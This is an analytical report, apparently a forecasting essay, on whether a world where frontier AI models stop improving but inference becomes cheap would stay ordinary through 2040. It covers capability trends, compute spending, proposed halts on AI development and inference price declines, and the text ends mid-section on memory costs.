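# If frontier AI stopped improving but became cheap for everyone: would 2040 be business as usual?

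## What the question means and where AI stood in December 2026

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. For years, each generation has been more capable than the last, while the price of any given level of ability has fallen. Most thinking about the future of AI assumes that both trends will continue. This report considers a future in which the best models stop improving, the cost of running them keeps falling, and nearly everyone can use them by 2040. The question is whether that world would be ordinary and stable.

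One reason to ask is that planners need a baseline. A ministry that has to size a power grid or a pension system cannot wait to learn whether the next breakthrough arrives, and it helps to know what is coming even if none does. Another reason is that many people already hold this picture of the future, often without having chosen it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, remarked in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, that most people who think about AI progress imagine "just current Claude, but there's more of them", with companies that have had time to get better at using it. (Claude is the model family of the developer Anthropic.)

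Kokotajlo does not expect progress to stop, but he suggested that even if it stopped completely, a revolution comparable in size to the internet would still unfold over the next twenty years. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, says more bluntly that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because existing systems are already capable enough to change work and culture. Whether a world with frozen models would be ordinary is disputed, and much of the dispute is about what "frozen" and "ordinary" mean.

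### Training, inference and three kinds of stop

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for any given input. Training sets these numbers. A developer runs enormous amounts of text, and then practice problems with scored answers, through thousands of chips, and software adjusts the parameters until the output improves. The parameters stay fixed after training ends. Inference is running the finished model to do work, and unlike training, it costs money with each use. Both require compute, meaning chips and the processing they supply, but they can take place in different buildings. Kokotajlo distinguishes data centres that train new models from those that serve customers, and a government could in principle shut the first kind and leave the second running.

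Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the company's best public model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. A 10,000-word document is about 13,000 tokens, so writing one costs about 50 cents, not counting the tokens the model uses for reasoning. Forlini's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026) puts those prices 20% below OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra and describes an industry in a price war.

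Some developers go further and publish their models' parameters. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter these open-weight models without the developer's permission. Nobody can take the published models back, so in a world where progress has stopped, copies will still be running in 2040 if anyone wants them, even if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the product.

In the narrowest sense, only the models stop improving. Nobody trains a better one, and the best parameters in use in 2040 are those of the stop-point, the date and level of capability at which improvement ended. Everything around the models can still change. Engineers can keep writing scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory, checks on its output and a way to divide work among many copies. Firms can keep discovering uses. Researchers call the gap between what existing models could do and what people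 use them for a capability overhang, and a freeze on models would leave all of that unused capability available. Kokotajlo expects so much change even after a halt because, he argues, people have barely begun to explore the scaffolding and businesses they could build on present models.

A much stronger assumption is that the best *system* anyone can build from the models also stops improving. Engineers would have to run out of better ways to organise, check and equip the models they have, and it is hard to think of an event that would cause this on the same day that progress in training ends. That the models are frozen therefore does not imply that what AI can do is frozen.

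A halt in releases is also different from a halt in progress. Developers finish and test models before selling them, and they do not offer every customer the same version. Anthropic explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. If developers stopped releasing new models but kept improving them in private, the public would see a plateau even though progress continued. The case worth examining is therefore one in which all models, public and private, stop improving, while scaffolding, prices and habits of use can still change.

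### What a stop in December 2026 would freeze

The leading public models at the end of 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but judged it poor at software engineering. The year's best-known results came from mathematics. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The company had written out its results in full in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the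 distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers within a day. In a 2025 conversation between Sevilla and Edelman, of the research group Epoch AI, one of them suggested that it would not be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years.

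Proofs are an odd guide to ordinary usefulness. A better one is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. For each model they then fit an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures, with the human time on the horizontal axis. Written out, the chance of success on a task of human length $t$ is

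$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon: at $t = h$ the fraction is one half whatever $\beta$ may be. The horizon is thus a length of human work, not the time for which the model runs. It is also the point at which the model fails as often as it succeeds, so a firm that needs near-certainty has to hand over much shorter tasks.

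At the start of 2026, the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. By March it was about twelve, for Claude Opus 4.6, although Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's assessment in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that update's figures second-hand: a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, and models frozen in December 2027 would have a horizon of about ten working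 weeks instead of one, so any claim about "frozen AI" needs a date.

These tasks have checkable answers, unlike much of working life. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard the group sets for its employees. More than a billion people nonetheless used AI by the end of 2026, and many of them might not notice for some time if it stopped improving. For many household purposes, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged Fable 5.2, the newest top model, not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, the model below it. For other uses, price is already the limit. Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks cannot justify the cost of Fable 5.2. For those tasks, a cheaper copy of the same model would matter even if a better model never came.

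### Earlier versions of the scenario

Kokotajlo asked an early version of this question in 2021, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the most discussed AI model. He asked which developments were likely by 2040 even without a superhuman AI or an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. He wanted to identify what a sensible person would plan for in any case. His tentative list included ten times cheaper energy for large computing centres, a hundredfold fall in the price of the relevant compute, models of GPT-3's size cheap enough to run for free, and chatbots with a billion daily users. World output would slightly less than double. His scenario excluded runaway progress but still allowed AI to improve, since he expected developers to train models with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-3.

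According to one of the replies, if there is still no transformative system by 2040, the most likely reason is that current methods failed on most real-world problems, in which case funding would dry up and chatbots would remain a poor substitute for a person. More generally, whatever stops progress may also limit how useful the existing models are. Kokotajlo found this plausible. The objection was strong in 2021, when nobody knew how far the methods would go. It is weaker for a stop in December 2026, because the models that proved the theorems and finished the week-long tasks will still be able to do so, whatever halts progress.

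The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak named this scenario "AI-Fizzle" in April 2023. It is the mildest of the five futures described in their *Five Worlds of AI*. In it, AI progress stalls fairly soon and the technology ends up like nuclear power, with its promise still mostly unrealised decades later. They suggested that politics might block AI, as many would argue happened to nuclear power, or that the data and computation required might rise so steeply with performance and reliability that humans remain more cost-effective in most jobs.

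The second route does not fit a world of cheap inference. A frozen 2026 frontier that everyone can afford looks closer in capability and cost to "Futurama", the next world on Aaronson and Barak's list, where AI proves hard theorems and does many expert tasks at a small fraction of the human cost while remaining a tool. But capability alone does not determine which world results, because Aaronson and Barak give almost the same technical assumptions to "AI-Dystopia", which has mass surveillance, heavy job losses and a tiny enriched elite. They add that some people might call the same future Futurama and others AI-Dystopia.

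LessWrong's wiki entry *AI-Fizzle* later applied the term to futures without transformative AI, in which the technology's overall effect stays smaller than that of the industrial or the computer revolution. That defines the scenario by its result, so anyone who calls a halt in model improvement a fizzle and concludes that its effects must be modest has assumed the answer.

Kokotajlo has since turned to a different kind of 2040. *AI 2040*, which his group, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group also considered an alternative called "Plan S", for shutting it all down. In its version of that plan, existing AIs keep running and new data centres may serve them, but nobody may create new AIs. This is very close to the supposition above, except that the halt is imposed by decree.

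### Four tests of stable business as usual

Keeping cause and result separate requires defining an ordinary 2040 in advance. Four tests are enough to define it, and a world could pass some and fail others.

Growth should stay in its historical range. Sevilla and Edelman put growth in modern economies at around 2% a year for the last seventy years. The world as a whole grows faster because poorer countries are catching up. Over the fourteen years from 2026 to 2040, growth of 2% a year would make an economy about a third larger, and 3% would make it about 50% larger. At 10%, a rate they discuss for 2035 if AI keeps advancing, it would nearly quadruple. Growth averaged around 2% over a period that included the arrival of the internet, so Kokotajlo could be right that models that had stopped improving would bring a change of that size, with offices and schools hardly recognisable, and growth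 could still stay in its historical range.

For 2040 to count as business as usual, most working-age adults must still live from work. This is separate from growth, since output can rise at an ordinary rate while wages fall or whole occupations close. Jobs would change, but wages must remain the normal way for adults to support themselves, and work must still provide a tax base and give people the bargaining power that comes from being needed. The AI Futures Project's recommended future fails this test because only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, however comfortable the citizens' dividend makes people.

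In a business-as-usual world, existing institutions should absorb shocks. A world fails this test when a shock leaves it working by different rules. A collapse in the value of AI companies, a wave of cyberattacks using cheap models, or an election fought over lost jobs would not by itself end business as usual, since ordinary decades also contain crashes and crises. The 2008 financial crisis was severe, but there were still banks, elections and payrolls afterwards.

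Finally, the stop has to last until 2040. A stop that lasts all fourteen years is different from one that ends after eight, with progress resuming on far more compute, even if the two look identical in 2034. How long a stop lasts depends a good deal on its cause. A chip shortage can ease in a few years, a treaty lasts as long as its signatories want it to, and a dead end in research lasts until somebody finds a way around it.

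## How progress at the frontier could stop

To keep making better models, developers need research ideas, data, compute and legal permission. Progress at the frontier could stop if they lacked any one of these, and the rest of the scenario depends on which one. If research hit a dead end, chip factories would keep running and prices would keep falling. A collapse in funding would slow training and probably also the fall in inference costs. A ban on training could leave every existing model in service.

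### A technical ceiling

For years developers have improved models mainly by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more compute. Every five years Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field, and the third panel reported in November 2026. The first of its twelve takeaways, listed in Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), is that scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years and is now "running into data and compute constraints". Constantin's *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026) reports the panel's finding that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much.

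The data shortage follows from how pretraining works. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. A developer with twice the compute can train on twice the text, but only if that text exists, and people write a limited amount of good text each year. Returns diminish even when data is plentiful. In experiments, a model's prediction error $L$ falls with training compute $C$ roughly as

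$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_{\infty}$ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the removable error.

The AI100 panel does not conclude that progress will stop. Constantin reports that its members think developers will turn to better algorithms, more compact models and letting models reason for longer. They expect the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace holds. One way around the data shortage is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and software rewards the attempts that score well. This requires problems with checkable answers, not more human writing. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 shows how much it can add. They are about equally good at predicting text,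 but Anthropic's internal index of capability scores GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, published these figures in December 2026, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Reinforcement learning could also reach a limit, because much work can't be checked against a known right answer. In addition, a finished model's parameters are fixed, so it doesn't improve over its first months in a job as an employee does. Developers can give it notes to reread, but if nobody finds a way for models to retain what they learn from experience, each generation might do better on tests and still start every job with no experience of it.

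*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a gap of this kind in data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is evidence of slower progress on real work, but not of a ceiling, since the horizon was still growing.

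### Fitting an S-curve to AI progress

A more formal argument for a ceiling comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. METR had fitted an exponential curve to its time horizons, which doubled about every seven months from 2019. Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

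$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{e^{x}}{1+e^{x}}$$

Here $h(d)$ is the horizon of a model released on date $d$, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the steepness and timing. A sigmoid looks like an exponential early on. It is steepest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling, and then flattens. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

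They also proposed a reason for the shape. In their second model, capability is the product of a base model $b$ and a reasoning ability $r$ that developers began adding in 2024:

$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Each component follows its own sigmoid. The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of evenly staggered sigmoids keeps growing quickly until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. On this account, the long exponential trend came from a series of separate inventions, and it will continue only if someone makes another with as large an effect as reasoning.

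The statistical evidence for this is thin. There are only 15 data points, and each curve is tested on the same points used to fit it. The simple sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, while the sigmoid minimises error in the horizon itself. That error depends mostly on the last few models, because their horizons are so much longer. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that the data cannot rule out either curve. They call continued exponential growth plausible and offer the plateau as an alternative, not a forecast.

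Later data counts against the simple version. The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of around two hours, so a curve with its inflection point there would level off at roughly four hours. By March 2026, METR's longest estimate was about twelve hours, with a lower bound above five. The two-part model is harder to refute because its forecast differs from METR's only after about July 2026. But in November, Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research.

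Another possible weakness is the time-horizon measure itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the earlier growth look less impressive and the gains since 2025 look more impressive. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

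A technical ceiling would stop little except the large jumps between model generations. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a set of scenarios from Germany's appliedAI Institute, describes a plateau in which models still become more reliable, faster and cheaper, and adapting them to particular fields brings modest improvements. Researchers would keep looking for the next invention, with as much compute as before.

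### Running short of money or materials

Training compute is the amount spent on a training system multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. From 2022 to 2028, the compute behind the largest training runs is on course to grow about 3.55 times a year, mostly because spending is rising. The compute a dollar buys grows only about 1.4 times a year, so if spending stops rising, training compute will slow to that rate. A 2,000-fold increase would then take more than 22 years instead of six.

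Spending cannot keep rising at the recent pace for long. The largest training system of 2028 might cost $140 billion. To maintain the trend, spending has to multiply by about 2.5 each year (3.55 divided by 1.4), and at that rate a single system would cost more than the world's annual output by about 2035. The trend must therefore slow before then, unless chips start to improve much faster.

Spending may also grow. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies were investing about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI recovered from a crash in the same way, and a company spent two years' investment on one training system, the largest system of 2050 might cost $840 billion, which implies growth of 8–9% a year from 2028. Together with better chips, that growth would multiply training compute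 by about 1.5 each year.

Counting chips instead of dollars gives a similar answer. In the boom years, chips become about 1.35 times as efficient each year, factories make 1.65 times as many AI chips, and the share of them used in a single training run grows 1.5 times. Together, these increase the computing power used in a single run about 3.4 times a year. The share cannot rise above one, so it has to stop growing. Production also slows once AI chips have used up the spare capacity of the most advanced factories and manufacturers have to build new ones. If production then grew 1.3 times a year and efficiency 1.2 times, computing power per run would grow about 1.55 times a year.

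| After 2028 | Yearly growth in training compute | Time to grow 2,000-fold | Increase from 2028 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending rises as in 2022–28 | 3.55 times | 6 years | 4 million-fold |
| Spending recovers slowly | 1.55 times | 17 years | 190-fold |
| Spending stays flat | 1.4 times | 22–23 years | 57-fold |
| Spending stays flat and chips stop improving | none | never | none |

The last row reflects a serious objection. Chip designers improve their chips by spending more on research each year. If chip sales stop growing, research budgets may stop growing too, and chips may stop improving. Against this, the compute a dollar buys has kept rising even though the older trend of growth in the number of transistors on a chip has mostly ended. Wider use of AI would also support chip sales for some years after training budgets level off.

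Even so, with flat funding, developers would have 57 times as much training compute in 2040 as in 2028, before counting any better algorithms, so progress would slow down. A lack of money would stop it only if investors withdrew, and there is some reason to think they might. According to Constantin, the AI100 panel found that investment in AI had surpassed earlier booms but that the returns did not yet show in macroeconomic data or company accounts. If investors withdrew, AI companies would lose much of their value and might cancel training runs, but the chips already in place would still work.

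Land and power could also run short, partly for political reasons. In the week before the AI100 report came out, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Votes like these constrain inference as much as training, and customers would still want more inference if models stopped improving.

### A halt by decision

Governments or developers could also choose to stop frontier development while they still had money, data and ideas. Plan S, the AI Futures Project's shutdown scenario, aims to end frontier AI research worldwide by 2030. It forbids both training runs and research on algorithms, since a better algorithm could produce a more capable model on the same chips. Existing models could keep running.

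The AI Futures Project does not recommend Plan S. It prefers its proposed delay to 2040, Plan A, which it calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the researchers' view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

Either plan requires governments to know where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal in which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. China might agree because it shares some of the same fears and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised Kokotajlo's case for the plan, estimate that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars at first and add 0.1–1% to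 the cost of each new data centre.

Plan S would be harder to police in one respect, because chips that serve existing models can also train new ones. Inspectors would have to check what each running data centre was doing, and researchers could still develop new algorithms outside data centres. Supporters of an international treaty against superintelligence have drafted a full text. They concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

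In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Its scope is disputed. A November article in the magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, argued that the bill would cover systems already in use. If so, the bill would remove some of the cheap AI that Plan S leaves in place.

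On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a looser arrangement, which would limit how far AI may exceed human ability and require proof of adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities grow (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt it competitively.

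Any such limit needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a pretrained model is about the next fragment of text, so lower is better. OpenAI tests its models on private code excluded from their training and tracks the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had passed a concrete milestone.

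Kaplan replied on 4 December, accepting the aim but objecting to the measure, because each developer tests its models on its own code and the scales are not comparable. A cap on pretraining would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. For example, a limit based on perplexity would treat GPT-4o and o1 as equals. Kaplan raised the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, whereas neither OpenAI essay includes outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief.

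Even a well-measured limit of this kind would stop progress only until safety research produced adequate safeguards. Meanwhile, developers could sell their existing models, make them cheaper and build better software around them.

### How likely is a stop?

Few forecasters have estimated the probability of a plateau. In August 2026, the appliedAI Institute gave a 5% chance of a plateau over the following 36 months, a 50% chance of progress at the recent pace and a 45% chance of faster progress. Its plateau scenario allows marginal improvement, so the chance of a complete stop must be below 5%. But the institute defined its scenarios by the speed of technical progress and set policy choices aside, so we can infer little from the 5% about the chance of a deliberate halt.

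A three-year forecast also covers only three of the fourteen years to 2040. If every three-year stretch carried the same independent 5% chance of a plateau, the probability of at least one by 2040 would be about 21%. This is a rough guide at best, since the pressure on spending grows in the 2030s, and a plateau that began in 2030 could still end before 2040. In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, judged a plateau by 2030 plausible, which is compatible with any of these figures.

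Evidence from inside the industry suggests that progress is accelerating. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) concluded that AI capability was not plateauing. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to research. If that is right, AI is now helping to produce new ideas, which makes the shortage of ideas that the S-curve argument relies on less likely.

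The AI Futures Project's forecasters shortened their timelines after reading METR's estimate. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Their timelines are at the short end of expert opinion, but if they are even roughly right, progress is unlikely to hit a technical ceiling in the next few years, and a decision to halt becomes the main way it could stop.

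People who expected AI to slow down have a poor record. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, were among those furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names the year of a plateau. It is weaker evidence that progress will never plateau, because a trend that follows an S-curve also exceeds cautious forecasts until it starts to level off.

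Frontier progress therefore looks unlikely to stop in December 2026, since that would take an immediate worldwide halt or a dead end that nobody has yet noticed. Limits on spending will probably stop it between 2029 and 2035, and Plan S aims to stop it in 2030. In either case, the last models would be several generations better than today's. At the recent pace, two more years would lengthen time horizons about a hundredfold, to roughly two working years.

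## How cheap and plentiful inference could become by 2040

If frontier AI stopped improving, the price of inference would determine how many people could use the last frontier models, and for what. That price has fallen quickly in recent years, but some of the causes depend on frontier progress and would end with it. Projecting the price to 2040 requires separating those causes from the ones that would continue.

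### Four factors in the price of a task

The price $P$ of a finished piece of work is a product of four factors:

$$P = N \times c \times k \times m$$

$N$ is the number of tokens the model reads and writes to finish the task, including failed attempts. Each token takes $c$ units of computation, each unit costs $k$, and the seller charges $m$ times its cost. Halving all four would cut the price of the task to one-sixteenth.

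Token counts have mostly been rising. Models that reason at length before answering write far more than their predecessors. An agent, a model that works through a task step by step, may take 20 to 100 turns, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarises a talk by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Many of the extra tokens come from the agent rereading its own earlier work, so better scaffolding can remove some of them.

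Engineers can reduce the computation per token in several ways. They can store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, or train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. They can also build a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, for example, has 744 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for any one token. The cost of computation depends on chips, buildings and electricity, and the seller's margin depends on competition.

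Which of these would keep falling depends on what caused the stop.

| Factor | Research hits a ceiling | Funding dries up | Governments ban training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | Keeps falling for some years | Falls more slowly | Falls only through better scaffolding |
| Computation per token | Falls as small models catch up with the best | Falls more slowly | Falls only through better software for running models |
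| Cost of computation | Keeps falling | Drops after a crash, then falls slowly | Keeps falling |
| Seller's margin | Shrinks as rival models converge | Shrinks, unless few sellers survive | Shrinks where several firms sell similar models |

If frontier AI stopped improving because of a technical ceiling, developers could still use distillation, because a new small model that only matches the old frontier doesn't improve on the best models. Plan S would rule out distillation because it forbids creating new AIs of any size.

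### How fast prices have fallen

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists GPT-3 at $60 per million tokens in June 2020 and Google's much better Gemini 2.0 Flash at 10 cents in February 2025, a 600-fold fall. But the highest price on the same list is $150 per million tokens, for OpenAI's o1-pro, and a model with a low price per token may need a great many tokens.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with this by pricing whole tests. They took the number of tokens each model used on a test and multiplied it by the lowest price that any provider charged, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The tests were GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). For each one they fitted

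$$\log(\text{price}_{it}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}_i) + \beta_2\, t + \epsilon_{it}$$

where $i$ is the model, $t$ is time, and $\beta_2$ is the rate at which the price of a given score changes. Their main sample left out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price.

The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions, 11.7 on the mathematics and 4.7 on the software repairs. The software result comes from only 13 observations, and its 90% interval includes a rise in price. The intervals run from 2.4 to 11.5 for science and from 5.3 to 26 for mathematics, so "5 to 10 times a year" is a fair but loose summary.

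To find the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models separately. Anyone can sell access to these, so their prices should be close to cost. On both tests with enough data, open-weight prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves roughly 3.2 for better algorithms, including smaller models that do the same work. Overall prices fell faster than open-weight prices, by a further factor of 1.2 a year for science and 2.5 for mathematics, which would reflect shrinking margins. Margins can shrink only until price meets cost, so this last factor cannot repeat every year for 14 years.

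Epoch AI's own series shows a faster fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors were covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall.

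The most important result for a world of frozen models is that sellers hardly ever cut the price of a model already on the market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices to measure the change from January 2025 to July 2026 in two ways. Individual models' prices, tracked from month to month, fell only about 7% a year. The estimated price of a given level of capability, across all models on sale, fell about 40% a year, with an interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The whole difference came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

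New models have accounted for nearly all of the fall in prices so far, but sellers had little reason to discount an old model when they could replace it with a better one. If models stopped improving, price would be one of the few things left to compete on. Something like this competition had begun by the autumn of 2026. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch. American businesses on the spending platform Ramp paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, compared with $1.15 in March. Part of that 41% fall came from customers moving to simpler models, so the price of any given quality fell by less.

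None of these figures measures the price of ordinary work. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen at all. That test used token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so it cannot refute the 13-fold figure. Exam answers can be checked against a key, but a customer who wants a contract or a piece of software also pays for retries and for somebody to check the result.

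### Why the best results became more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the highest score available grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the test, even as the price of a fixed score fell. These estimates rest on a handful of record-setting models per test, but the rise is easy to explain. If inference becomes ten times cheaper and the next small improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

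The price of a given score can fall even as the cost of reaching a record score rises. Suppose a record score costs $100 this year. Next year the same score costs $20, and a new, higher record costs $300. The new record costs 15 times as much as the old one does by then, because developers used larger models and longer reasoning to reach it. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending on inference.

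If frontier AI stopped improving, the best performance would become a fixed level, and the cost of reaching it should start to fall, as it does for any other fixed level. Total bills could still rise if customers bought more inference per task, since the same model often does better with more attempts.

The rising cost of frontier work still affects the price at which the last models launch. If that cost triples each year until improvement stops in 2030, few customers will be able to afford those models at first, and there will be less time for prices to fall by 2040.

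### Chips, memory and the cost of computation

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It barely rose until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The series is less useful for inference because it counts arithmetic operations and ends in 2025.

To write each token, a chip has to fetch the parameters it needs and its record of the conversation from memory. The speed at which a model writes therefore depends mainly on how fast data can move out of memory. Memory became scarce in 2026, and Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, reports that contract prices for standard memory chips rose by about 90% in one quarter. Memory now makes up 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's components. New factories won't add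 meaningful supply until 2027–28, and a leading manufacturer has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

Matsuoka therefore measures cost in dollars per petabyte of data moved:

$$\text{cost per petabyte} = \frac{\text{purchase cost} + \text{power} + \text{operations (all per hour)}}{\text{petabytes moved per hour}}$$

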